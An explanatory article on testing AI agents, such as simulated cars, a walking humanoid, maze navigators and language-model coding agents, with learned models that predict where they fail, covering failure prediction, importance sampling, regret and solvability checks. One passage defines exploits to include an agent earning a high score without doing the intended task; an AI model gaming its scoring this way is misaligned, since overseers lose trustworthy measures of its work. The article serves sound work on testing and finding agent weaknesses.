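# Testing AI agents with learned models of their performance: finding unsolved tasks, failures and exploits

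## Why test an agent with a model of its own performance

A performance model is a learned model that takes a description of a task and predicts how well a particular AI agent will do on it. It outputs a number, usually the agent's estimated score or probability of failure, and takes little compute to run. Testers use performance models to decide which tests to run when each real test is slow, expensive or dangerous and failures are too rare to find by chance. Research papers mostly call them surrogate models or failure predictors.

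An agent here is a system that acts over many steps to complete a task, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that edits files and runs commands. A run is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. Many of the agents in this literature learned their task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

### A car on generated roads

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tested an agent that drives a car in a simulator. The agent receives images from a front camera and sets the steering and throttle. The simulator builds each road from a list of twelve commands, each with a number attached. For example, a few entries might produce a straight two units long, then a left-hand bend of three units at 15.2 degrees each, 45.6 degrees in all. The whole list is the configuration,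 which is the full set of task parameters for one test. Changing one number produces a different road, and so a different test.

Some lists don't make a sensible road, so Biagiola and Tonella ruled out roads that cross themselves or have bends sharper than 170 degrees. They also required at least three curves, one of them of 120 degrees or more, to keep the task from being trivial.

During a run, the car gets a bonus at every waypoint, a small penalty for each moment that passes, and another small penalty that grows as it strays from the middle of the road. Leaving the road counts as a failure and ends the run with a large penalty. The return is the total of these bonuses and penalties over the run. Because return measures how well a run went rather than just whether it failed, an agent can have an excellent average return and still fail occasionally.

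This driving agent trained for 11,274 runs, until it had completed 100 in a row without a failure. A tester who looked only at that record would have called it finished. Biagiola and Tonella then tested it on sets of 100 random roads. It drove each road ten times, and they counted a failure only if the car left the road in more than half of the attempts. On average, it failed on about one road in each set. All the failing roads they found, by this and other methods, were drivable, since the same agent completed them after some extra training on them. They were unsolved tasks, meaning tasks that can be completed but that this agent, as it stood, failed.

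### What random testing costs

Random testing means running an agent on configurations drawn at random from the ordinary distribution. The agent's base rate is the share of those configurations on which it fails. At a base rate of one in a hundred, random testing is tedious but works. It becomes less practical as agents improve and fail less often.

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that *N* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about exp(−*Np*) for small *p*. The chance of having seen no failures is therefore about 37% after 1/*p* runs, 14% after 2/*p* runs and 5% after 3/*p* runs. Establishing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some level ε thus takes about 3/ε runs without a failure.

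*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues from the AI laboratory DeepMind, puts the requirement at 1/ε runs or more, which is best read as a minimum. (The paper also mistakenly puts the chance of a clean record after 2/*p* runs at more than half; its own formula gives the 14% above.) In the paper's example, a car company judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles first to be reasonably confident that its car fails rarely enough to do more good than harm.

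The numbers for real roads are of the same order. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of their examples, in which showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a failure. The 3/ε rule gives the same figure.

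Such distances are now within reach. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has driven twice the distance in the DeepMind example, though still less than 275 million miles. But a company collects miles on that scale by running the service, and it should know whether the car is safe before then. The formula also assumes that the agent stays unchanged for the whole distance, so a developer who updates the software halfway has, strictly speaking, to restart the count.

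Simulation reduces the resources each run takes, but not the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing, which fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, more than the agent had needed to learn the task. The expected wait for the first fall was 77 hours.

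Researchers routinely measure the average performance of agents, and random testing does this well as long as no single outcome is far larger than the rest. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 600 random runs are enough to be 95% sure that the true average is no more than 0.05 below the measured one, however rare the bad runs are. But the number of runs this bound requires grows with the square of the range of scores. If one crash can subtract a thousand times as much as an ordinary run can add, the same guarantee requires roughly 600 million runs.

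Money can also limit testing, even when failures are common. Agents fail many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for language-model agents, but *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an average evaluation on it at $350 to $500.

### Predict first, then run

Testers can use a model's quick predictions of an agent's performance to reduce the number of slow simulator runs. The model usually takes an environment configuration and returns a probability of failure without running a simulation, as *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *DREAMTEST* that validating one generated test in a simulator can take tens of seconds, while their model scores a configuration in about a millisecond. Even when combining predictions from ten copies of the model, they could rank 3,000 candidates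 in half a minute.

The model needn't be very good to be worth having. Suppose the car fails on one random road in a hundred, and on one in ten of the roads that the model ranks highest. Fifty real runs on random roads will then turn up half a failure on average, and fifty on the high-ranked roads will turn up five. (The figures are invented, but the first is about right: with 50 random runs on generated roads, Xu and colleagues found fewer than one failure that they did not already have on record.)

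In practice, testers use the model in a loop. They first collect outcomes, that is, pairs of a configuration and what the agent did on it. Training logs often already contain these pairs, including enough failures by earlier, weaker versions of the agent for the model to learn from. Testers train the model on the pairs and use it to score far more new configurations than they could run the agent on. They then run the real agent on the most promising ones, in a simulator or in the world. Each of these validation runs confirms or refutes the model's prediction.

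Depending on their purpose, testers can then add the new outcomes to the data and run another round, or stop and report the confirmed failures to whoever can repair the agent. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) takes the first approach, refitting the model after each batch of real runs. After a repair, the old model no longer describes the agent, so the testers have to start the loop again.

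A prediction never counts as a test result. Xu and colleagues state that their model only sets priorities, while the simulator "remains the oracle that confirms each outcome". If the model scores a harmless road as dangerous, the tester wastes one run and discovers the error, but if it scores a dangerous road as harmless, the tester skips that road and the error goes unnoticed. A confirmed failure is therefore solid evidence even when the model is poor, whereas a low predicted risk is only as reliable as the model.

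Validation runs also have limits. When chance affects the outcome, one run may not be conclusive, which is why Biagiola and Tonella drove each road ten times. And a crash in a simulator doesn't show that the agent would crash on a real road, and the performance model can't determine whether it would.

### One failure, many failures, or a rate

Testers have different goals, and each requires using the model in a different way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For agents with learned performance models, a slightly different division is useful: finding one failure, finding a varied set of failures, or estimating the failure rate.

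One failure is enough to refute a claim that the agent never fails, or to give an engineer something to debug. A tester who needs only one can run the configuration that the model rates most likely to make the agent fail. Uesato and colleagues point out that with a perfect predictor, the fastest method would be to run the worst configuration repeatedly until the agent failed.

Picking only the tests with the highest predicted scores is a poor way to get a varied set. The fifty highest-scoring roads may all contain much the same bend, and fifty crashes on one bend probably point to one defect. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods that search for individual failures have this drawback, as they tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The tester has to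 accept some tests with lower predicted risk to get more variety, so *The Pursuit of Diversity* makes diversity a second goal of the search, alongside the failure score.

Estimating a failure rate is harder still, because the share of failures among tests chosen for being dangerous gives almost no indication of how often the agent fails in ordinary use. For example, if an agent fails on half of all roads with a hairpin and on no others, and one road in a hundred has a hairpin, its true failure rate is 0.5%. A tester who tries 100 random roads has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead chooses 100 roads so that half have hairpins, about 25 runs fail, but the raw rate of 25% is far too high. Hairpins are fifty times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so each failure should count as one fiftieth of a failure. The 25 failures then count as half a failure in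 100 runs, which gives the true rate of 0.5%.

Importance sampling tests some configurations more often than they occur, then reweights the results so that the estimated failure rate stays correct on average. The performance model indicates which configurations to oversample. If the agent also fails on a kind of road that the tester never includes, reweighting cannot account for those failures. Estimating the failure rate therefore requires tests that reach every kind of failure, whereas a search for a single failure can stop once it finds one.

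Unsolved tasks are gaps in the agent's competence. For example, a driving agent may run off a particular road even though nobody designed the road to make it fail. In an exploit, either another party takes advantage of the agent by creating a situation in which it reliably does badly, or the agent takes advantage of the scoring by earning a high score without doing the intended task.

### Where the idea comes from

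The statistical methods behind this idea are older than AI agents. Rare-event simulation estimates very small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen, and importance sampling is one of its main tools. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a complete self-driving system on a simulated highway and evaluated the system 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling. They also explained why random sampling needs so many runs to estimate the rate of a rare event. For an event with probability *p*, the number of runs grows as 1/*p* divided by the square of the acceptable relative error, so estimating the rate to within about 10% takes on the order of 100/*p* runs.

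Their method measured how close the car came to a collision, so even a safe run could help guide the search toward failures. Many agents' tests give only a pass or fail result, and when failures are as rare as the humanoid's falls, those results provide almost no guidance. Uesato and colleagues got around this by training a failure predictor on data from less robust versions of the same agent, and most of the later work builds on that approach.

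Software-testing researchers took up this approach in 2023. The DeepMind group had drawn a large batch of configurations and picked the worst. Biagiola and Tonella instead used the predictor to guide a search, altering a road piece by piece to raise its predicted risk. DREAMTEST, from October 2026, follows the same line of research but replaces the single pass-or-fail prediction with a world model, a learned model that predicts the run step by step.

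The approach has also spread to other agents that are expensive to run. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues predicted how changes in lighting, background or table height would affect a robot arm's performance before anyone set up those conditions, then checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials. Ge and colleagues (2026) predicted which programming tasks a language-model agent would solve, then checked the predictions against recorded results held out of their predictive model's training data.

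## Defining the tests, the outcome and an unsolved task

Before testers train a performance model, they must decide which features of the task to vary, what result to record for each run, and which failures to count as the agent's fault. If they choose badly, a more accurate model will only lead the search to the wrong tests faster.

### The Parking environment

Parking is a simulated car park with 20 slots. The agent controls the throttle and steering of one car and has to bring it into a given slot, facing the right way, before time runs out. At each moment it loses points in proportion to its distance from the slot. Reaching the slot earns a fixed bonus, while hitting a parked car ends the run with a large penalty. Biagiola and Tonella modified the simulator so that a tester can set four parameters at the start of a run:

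- the goal slot, numbered from 1 to 20;
- the car's heading, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, where the whole range is one full rotation;
- the car's starting position, with *x* between −10 and 10 and *y* between −5 and 5;
- the set of slots that already have cars in them.

In one configuration, the car starts at the centre with a heading of 0, parked cars occupy slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and the goal is slot 20. If each of the other 19 slots can be full or empty, there are more than ten million combinations of goal and parked cars alone.

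A valid configuration must also leave the goal slot empty and keep the car's starting position within set limits. The limit on *x* keeps the car from starting too far away, and the limit on *y* keeps it from starting too close to the parked cars to manoeuvre. Biagiola and Tonella intend these rules to ensure that an agent can complete the task from any valid start. This is plausible for an open car park, but they relied on the design of the rules and did not check each configuration separately. One of the paper's worked examples breaks the rules by starting the car at *y* = 7.5, outside the permitted range.

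The performance model receives each configuration as 24 numbers: the goal slot, the heading, a one or zero for each of the 20 slots, and the two coordinates. Headings of 0.01 and 0.99 point in almost the same direction but are at opposite ends of the scale, so the model has to learn from data that they are similar.

The list of parameters also limits what the tests can find. Tyre grip isn't on it, for example, so searching over these 24 numbers can't show whether the agent parks badly on ice.

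### Why failure is a probability

Uesato and colleagues divide everything that affects a run into two parts. The tester sets the configuration, *x*. Everything else that varies, in the agent or in its environment, goes into *Z*, which the tester neither controls nor observes. The outcome of a run is *c*(*x*, *Z*), which equals 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Because *Z* changes from run to run, the agent may fail on a configuration once and pass on it the next time. The natural quantity to predict is therefore the probability of failure at each configuration:

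*f*(*x*) = P(*c*(*x*, *Z*) = 1)

The agent's overall failure rate is the average of *f*(*x*) over the configurations that occur in ordinary use. An agent that fails every time on one road in a hundred can have the same rate as an agent that fails on one run in a hundred on every road. A performance model is useful for testing the first agent but not the second, because every road is equally dangerous for the second.

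Testers partly choose which variables belong to *x* and which to *Z*. If the Parking simulator placed the parked cars at random and the tester didn't record where, their positions would belong to *Z*, and the same heading and goal slot would sometimes produce a crash and sometimes not. Including their positions in *x* makes the outcome easier to predict from the configuration but gives the model 20 more inputs to learn about.

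Randomness also means that testing takes more runs. Biagiola and Tonella needed one run per configuration in Parking, but ten in the driving task and in Humanoid, a walking task whose simulator also gives varying results. Parking accounted for only 10,000 of the 210,000 runs in their comparison.

Their more-than-half rule for counting failures keeps flukes out of the results, but it also misses some real dangers. Suppose a car has a 30% chance of leaving a certain road on each run. It will leave the road in six or more of ten runs only about 5% of the time, so the test will nearly always record a pass. For a safety test, it would be better to report the estimated probability or to set the threshold according to how bad the failure is.

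### What the model should predict

Pass or fail is the simplest outcome to record. The simulator usually reports it, and the only judgement needed is how to define failure. However, it does not distinguish a car that parks smoothly from one that avoids a collision by a centimetre. It also gives the model little to learn from when failures are rare. In one experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained agents on easier versions of their tasks. After they dropped the first 30% of the training runs, when agents fail almost regardless of the configuration, only 17 failures remained for Parking and 13 for driving.

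They decided that this was too few to train a pass-or-fail predictor and switched to a continuous measure of how close the agent came to failing. For driving, they used the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. For the walking robot, they used the smallest margin between the height of its abdomen and the limits that define a fall. For Parking, they used the length of the run, because they reasoned that an agent that takes a long time is struggling. They rescaled each measure to between 0 and 1, where 0 means failure.

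A continuous measure gives some information about every run, including successful ones, but someone has to design it for each task, and it may not track the failures that matter. Run length is one such measure. In the easier version of Parking there were no parked cars, so the agent could fail only by running out of time, and a long run was a near-failure. With parked cars, an agent could crash in the first few seconds, which would look like an easy success if judged by run length alone, while a slow run might only mean that the agent was careful.

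Continuous measures also help when an agent fails nearly every task. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models that process both images and text solved 6 of 150 maze episodes between them, and two newer ones solved 18 of 100. At those rates, pass-or-fail results can hardly distinguish one bad attempt from another. The researchers used the maze environment's exact solver to rate the difficulty of each maze and to give partial credit for incomplete attempts.

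The return, the agent's total score for a run, might seem like a ready-made continuous measure. Its weakness is that some configurations give low scores to everyone. A car that starts far from its slot in Parking loses more points on the way than one that starts next to it, even if it drives perfectly. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with a better reference:

regret(*x*) = reference return at *x* − agent's expected return at *x*

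In an invented example, the best possible score is −20 from a distant start and −5 from a near one. An agent that scores −21 from the distant start and −15 from the near one has a regret of 1 at the first and 10 at the second. A search for low return would pick the distant start, although the agent did almost as well as possible there, while a search for high regret would pick the near start, where it could have scored much higher. Regret has also guided a search for weaknesses in football-playing agents.

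Finding a reference is difficult. In a maze, a program can calculate the best possible return from the shortest path to the goal, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Few tasks allow this. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses a second learning agent as the reference and measures regret as the difference between the two agents' scores. This works without a solver, but it misses weaknesses that the two agents share. If both fail a task, the measured regret is about zero even when a better agent could have completed it. Using a second agent also roughly doubles the number of runs.

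Ranking tests by regret can mislead a tester even when the reference is perfect. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes an experiment with ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones, in which the agent scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The agent can't see which arm of the T leads to the goal, so it has to guess. The reference return is +1 and the average return from guessing is 0, so the average regret is 1, and the agent can't reduce it by becoming more skilled. When the researchers used perfect regret to choose training mazes, their method chose almost only T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary mazes. A tester who ranked tests by regret would similarly fill the report with failures caused by missing information.

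### Unsolved or unsolvable

Before testers call a task unsolved, they have to check separately that it can be completed, because a validation run can only confirm that the agent fails it. If the task is impossible, the run still ends in failure and the prediction of failure still looks correct.

A search for failures makes this problem worse. Suppose Parking allowed a car in the goal slot, and a tester generated 1,000 configurations, 100 of which had the goal slot occupied. If the agent fails on 1% of the other 900, there are 100 impossible tasks and 9 unsolved ones. A good performance model would soon learn that the agent always fails when the goal slot is occupied, and would rank those 100 configurations first. The tester could run the top 50, see the agent fail on all of them, and learn nothing about the agent.

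*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. Its tool, AIProbe, generates varied configurations and gives each one to the agent and to a separate planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner uses the simulator to determine where actions lead, but not the agent's own model of the task. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner succeeds on the same configuration, and to the configuration if the planner finds no safe solution.

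One of Mehta and colleagues' test environments was Lava, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The number of lava squares could range from none to the whole grid. On average, 6,815 of every 10,000 configurations were impossible, and the agent solved all of the other 3,185. Without the planner to identify the impossible configurations, a tester would have reported a 68% failure rate for an agent that made no mistakes. An agent whose inputs omitted the lava failed about 2,138 of the solvable configurations.

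They also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write 10,000 Lava configurations on which the agent would probably fail. The number of failures rose to 8,793. Because the agent had solved every solvable task, it seems likely that it again failed only impossible ones. If so, the request for harder tests mostly produced more impossible tasks.

Lava is an extreme case. In a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance task, only about 25 of 10,000 configurations were impossible. The share of impossible configurations depends on how many ways the parts of a test can conflict. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) studies training environments that combine a generated task, such as a list of things to do, with a generated level, such as a map to do them in. As tasks and levels become more complicated, random pairs are less likely to be solvable. The paper's training method, ATLAS, favours solvable pairs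 near the limit of the agent's ability.

A plan that works proves that a task can be solved, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the planner stopped too soon. In the game Flappy Bird, AIProbe's planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations. Mehta and colleagues also compared it with breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length. With half an hour per configuration, breadth-first search found only 20 impossible Flappy Bird tasks, while AIProbe's planner labelled 817 impossible. AIProbe's planner only samples sequences of actions, so many of those 817 labels may mean "no plan found". It's safer to keep a third category, undecided, than to treat every unsuccessful search as proof that the task is impossible.

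The planner also needs a simulator that responds the same way each time. A walking robot failed in 7,880 of 10,000 configurations, but Mehta and colleagues couldn't determine how many of those failures the robot caused because of small variations in the physics engine.

A tester can more easily show that a task is solvable by finding another agent with the same controls that completes it. This works even if nobody has a planner for the task. The other agent can be a retrained version of the first, as it was for the roads where Biagiola and Tonella's agent failed. But if every available agent fails, the tester still doesn't know whether the task is impossible.

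A person can also try the task, though this is slow and makes sense only for failures that a tester plans to report. If the person sees only what the agent sees and completes the task reliably, then the available information is sufficient. A planner's success doesn't show this. In a T-maze, for example, the planner may find the goal by trying both arms in the simulator, while the agent gets one attempt and no clue. A task should therefore count as solvable only if some agent with the same information and controls could complete it reliably, not merely if a winning sequence of actions exists.

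Regret screens out some impossible tasks, but not all. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both the agent and the best possible reference score 0 on an impossible task, so regret is 0. Parking's score, however, includes a collision penalty. If the goal slot is occupied, the best an agent can do is wait nearby until time runs out, so an agent that drives into the parked car could have large regret even though the task was impossible. That crash may well be worth fixing, but it should be recorded separately from the unsolved tasks.

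### Whether to leave the training distribution

A tester can draw configurations from the distribution the agent trained on or choose ones outside it. Uesato and colleagues drew all their candidates from the training distribution, so every failure they found could also have occurred in ordinary use.

Biagiola and Tonella also say their tests stay within the training distribution, because they applied the same validity rules in testing and training. Satisfying those rules is a weaker condition, since their step-by-step search can reach a configuration that meets every rule but would almost never come up in random sampling. A failure there is a real defect, but it may add almost nothing to the failure rate.

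In a 2019 workshop paper, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigated 3D mazes from a first-person view and had reached human-level performance on average. They changed the structure of the mazes to make the agents do as badly as possible, rather than sampling mazes from the training generator. They used no performance model and measured each candidate maze by running the real agent in it. According to Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, the method directly minimised the agent's expected reward with derivative-free optimisation. The search tried changes to the maze and kept those that lowered the reward, without needing to know how the reward depends on each wall.

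The agents failed to find the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure, while the search did, and that the probability stayed high after many of the walls were removed. This makes it hard to blame the failures on contrived or impossible mazes, because removing a wall can't block an open route, and anyone can see whether the goal is reachable in a nearly empty maze. Adding or moving a wall can seal off the goal, so a search that makes such edits should check for a path after each one.

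Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes that defeated one agent often defeated others, even those with significantly different network architectures. This suggests that the failures came from something the agents shared, and the training mazes are an obvious candidate. If those mazes were biased, random tests from the same generator would be a poor way to detect it, because they would have the same bias.

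The main objection to this approach, raised by Biagiola and Tonella, is that running the agent at every step of the search becomes impractical in environments more complex than mazes. They used a performance model instead. But a performance model learns from configurations that the agent has already encountered, so its predictions are least reliable on the unfamiliar ones that Ruderman and colleagues wanted to explore. Measuring the real agent avoids that problem but requires many more runs.

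A developer could reasonably object that nobody trained the agent for the edited mazes and that it will never meet them. This objection is strong if the deployment conditions are fixed, as they might be for a robot in one warehouse. It is much weaker for a car, whose developers can't list every road in advance, and weaker still when the edited test is simpler than the ones the agent passes. In either case, testers should record which failures came from outside the training distribution. Engineers can use these failures to find defects, but testers should leave them out of any estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use unless they can say how often such configurations will occur.

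## Training a model to predict where the agent fails

A performance model has to learn from recorded failures, and a good agent produces very few. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 runs. Collecting 100 falls to train a pass-or-fail model would therefore take about 11 million random runs, more than 30 times as many as it took to train the humanoid. That many runs would already give the failure rate to within about 10%, so the tester would hardly need a model.

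### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The humanoid fell much more often earlier in its training, and the training log still contains those falls. Uesato and colleagues use them in what they call a continuation approach. They train the model on the outcomes of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and then apply it to the finished one. Each record consists of a configuration *x*, a marker *t* for the version of the agent, and whether that version failed. The model estimates

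*f*(*x*, *t*) = P(version *t* fails on *x*)

In the simplest case, *t* is the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1. Many training methods also add random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries new things, and this noise causes some of the failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore also gave the model the amount of noise as an input. To score configurations for the finished agent, a tester sets *t* to 1 and the noise to 0. The approach needs no new runs of the agent, because the model learns from runs already in the log.

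They explain why this works with a case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *t*) = *g*(*x*) *h*(*t*)

Here *g* depends only on how difficult the configuration is, and *h* only on how prone to failure the version is. As an invented example, suppose a hairpin has *g* = 0.5 and a gentle bend has *g* = 0.005, while an early version of a driving agent has *h* = 1 and the finished agent has *h* = 0.01. In 1,000 runs on each kind of road, the early version fails about 500 times on hairpins and 5 times on gentle bends. The finished agent fails about 5 times on hairpins and probably never on gentle bends. The early version therefore provides a hundred times as many failures from which to learn the same *g*. More generally, if a model needs a fixed number of failures to learn *g*, a version that fails *r* times as often provides them in 1/*r* as many runs.

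The finished agent's *h* remains hard to learn, because that agent almost never fails. Suppose the model puts it at 0.1, ten times too high. (Uesato and colleagues expect errors in this direction, since the model learns from weaker agents.) The model then predicts failure on 5% of hairpins and 0.05% of gentle bends, when the true figures are 0.5% and 0.005%. A tester looking for a failure would still try hairpins first. Importance sampling would also be unaffected, because the tester rescales the scores into sampling probabilities that add up to 1, which cancels any factor they all share. How *f* varies across configurations therefore matters much more than its overall level. But a tester who took the failure rate directly from the model would overestimate it tenfold.

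Real failures don't factorise this neatly. An agent might master hairpins and then start braking too late after long straights, so *g* would change during training. A neural network that takes both *x* and *t* can learn such a change, but only if the log contains enough failures from late in training.

The approach assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues accept that the approach is insufficient when the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Running the finished agent on the configurations where earlier versions failed is one way to check the assumption. When they did this with five humanoids, it took a median of about 10,000 runs to find the first fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five never fell on any of those configurations.

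The connection is similarly loose for other agents. In Parking, Biagiola and Tonella found 31 failures on average by replaying failures from the log, compared with about one from 100 random configurations. But when they trained agents on easier versions of their tasks, replay did no better than random testing in Parking and Humanoid. Xu and colleagues re-ran most of another Parking log and found that the finished agent passed at least 71 of the 132 configurations that the log recorded as failures. Recorded outcomes that the final agent no longer reproduces are called stale labels. The assumption seems good enough for deciding where to look first, but not for treating an old failure as a current one.

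The driving experiment was a harder test of the assumption. Uesato and colleagues had trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the ones they tested it on, and fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have come up in testing. The failure-prediction model still reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure from about 1,000 to 5, so what it had learned about difficult tracks also applied to easier tracks and a stronger driver.

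### Choosing the inputs and the network

Training time is a convenient but rough marker for the agent's version. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid from different points in training and ran each one 160,000 times. Reliability went up and down from one version to the next, and the last version was not especially reliable, so a model that assumes steady improvement will be wrong about some versions.

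In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) describe an agent by its behaviour instead. They feed each agent's neural network the same set of artificial observations and record its responses. A second network uses these responses, the agent's "fingerprint", to predict its return. Training also adjusts the artificial observations to make the responses more useful for prediction. Their experiments included small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and they predicted the average return over all starting states rather than the result for one configuration. Still, a failure predictor could take a fingerprint in place of *t*. Two agents that behave alike would then get similar predictions, even if one came from early in training and the other from late.

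Uesato and colleagues dropped the earliest runs, keeping the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. For driving, they trained a network with four layers of 32 units. The humanoid's late versions fell so rarely that they used a nearest-neighbour design to get more out of each fall. This finds the 32 most similar configurations in the log and gives each one a weight that is larger the closer it is. The predicted risk is

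(*b* + total weight of neighbours that failed) / (2*b* + total weight of all neighbours)

where *b* is a small number that the model learns. If every neighbour is so far away that its weight is close to zero, the prediction is about one half. For an agent that almost never fails, one half is an enormous risk, so unfamiliar configurations rise to the top of the list for testing. An ordinary network gives no such guarantee. It can assign a very low risk to a configuration that resembles nothing in its data, and the tester would then skip it.

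### A classifier that takes only the configuration

Biagiola and Tonella turned the idea into a testing tool called INDAGO and simplified the model. The model takes only the configuration as input, without markers for the version or the noise, and learns from configurations labelled pass or fail.

If the probability of failure factorises as *g*(*x*)*h*(*t*), a model that leaves out *t* can still predict the relative failure rates of different configurations. Averaging over all the versions in the log gives *g*(*x*) times a constant, provided that the agent met the same mix of configurations throughout training. If the probability doesn't factorise, the model blends the agent's old weaknesses with its current ones and can't separate them.

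INDAGO limits this problem by discarding the start of the log, when the agent still fails on almost any road. But discarding too much leaves too few failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella tried cut-offs from 5% to 80% of the log and compared the resulting models on held-out data. The best cut-off was 10% for Humanoid, 30% for driving and 50% for Parking, so testers have no standard cut-off to use for a new agent.

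Even then, passes far outnumber failures. After the 30% cut, the driving log had roughly 7,900 runs and 194 failures, and a model that always predicted a pass would have been right more than 97% of the time. INDAGO therefore weights each class according to its size:

weight of a class = *N* / (2 × number of runs in that class)

where *N* is the total number of runs. In the driving log, each failure gets a weight of about 20 and each pass about 0.5, so missing one failure costs the model as much as about 40 false alarms.

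The weighting also makes the classifier's scores higher than the true probability of failure. With these weights, a perfectly trained classifier would give a road with a true 1% chance of failure a score of about 0.29. More dangerous roads still score higher than safer ones, so a search can use the scores to rank roads.

The network is small, with one to four layers of 32 units. Biagiola and Tonella had at most about 10,000 examples, each described by only 24 or 47 numbers, and expected a larger network to overfit (memorise the examples instead of learning what they have in common). *The Pursuit of Diversity* uses the same kind of classifier for the same reasons and changes only the search. A later version of that work compared five types of model and, according to Xu and colleagues, the best one depended on the environment. The model needn't be a neural network. In Xu and colleagues' own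 comparison, a simple polynomial ranked failures better than INDAGO's network in Humanoid and driving.

### A regressor for logs with very few failures

When the log contains few failures, INDAGO can use a regressor, a model that predicts how close the agent came to failing instead of whether it passed or failed. Near-failures are also rarer than comfortable successes, so the regressor's training data needs weighting too. Biagiola and Tonella first smooth the histogram of recorded values, so that neighbouring values share their counts, and then give rarer values more weight.

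The researchers tested both designs on the agents they had trained on easier tasks, where the Parking and driving logs contained fewer than 20 failures each. With the same search method, the regressor led to 10 confirmed failures in 100 driving tests and the classifier to 3, while in Parking each led to 3. In Humanoid, the regressor led to 12 failures and the classifier to 3. The Humanoid log had 318 failures, so a shortage of failures can't fully explain the regressor's advantage. The robot's margin before a fall may be more informative than whether it fell.

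Xu and colleagues found that the classifier ranked failures better than the regressor on all three tasks. This advantage disappears on logs with more failures.

### Predicting where the agent will go

INDAGO's models predict the outcome directly from the configuration, although the outcome depends on everything the agent does in between. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (DSAGE), by Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), adds an intermediate prediction. DSAGE generates environments meant to draw out varied behaviour, including failure.

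In one experiment, a trained agent had to find its way through mazes on a 16 × 16 grid while observing only a 5 × 5 area around itself. Bhatt and colleagues ran the agent 50 times in each maze and recorded how often it visited each square and the average length of its path. An average of 648 steps, the time limit, meant that the agent never reached the goal.

DSAGE's predictor consists of two convolutional networks, a type of network suited to images and grids. The first takes the map of the maze and predicts how many times the agent will visit each square. The second uses the map and the predicted visits to estimate the outcomes the tester cares about, such as path length. Each test records the agent's actual visits, so the first network has a training target for every square, which gives it far more to learn from than a single pass or fail result.

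Adding the visit stage reduced the average error in path length from about 152 steps to 97. In a second experiment, with a program that plays Super Mario levels, it did not improve predictions of how often Mario would jump. The average error went from 6.5 jumps to 7.2 with the rest of the method unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues attribute the difference to the information in the visit counts. Path length is the sum of the visits to all squares, multiplied by a constant, so a model that predicts the visits has nearly predicted the path length. The number of jumps also depends on the order in which Mario reaches the squares, which the visit counts don't record. The maze is therefore a favourable case for the method, and a tester should expect less from it when failure depends on timing or speed.

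The errors were also largest where the true path was long, which is where the agent is close to failing. Small changes to a level can have a large effect there. For example, Mario may need many attempts at a barely possible jump, but removing one block can make it easy enough that he no longer needs the extra attempts.

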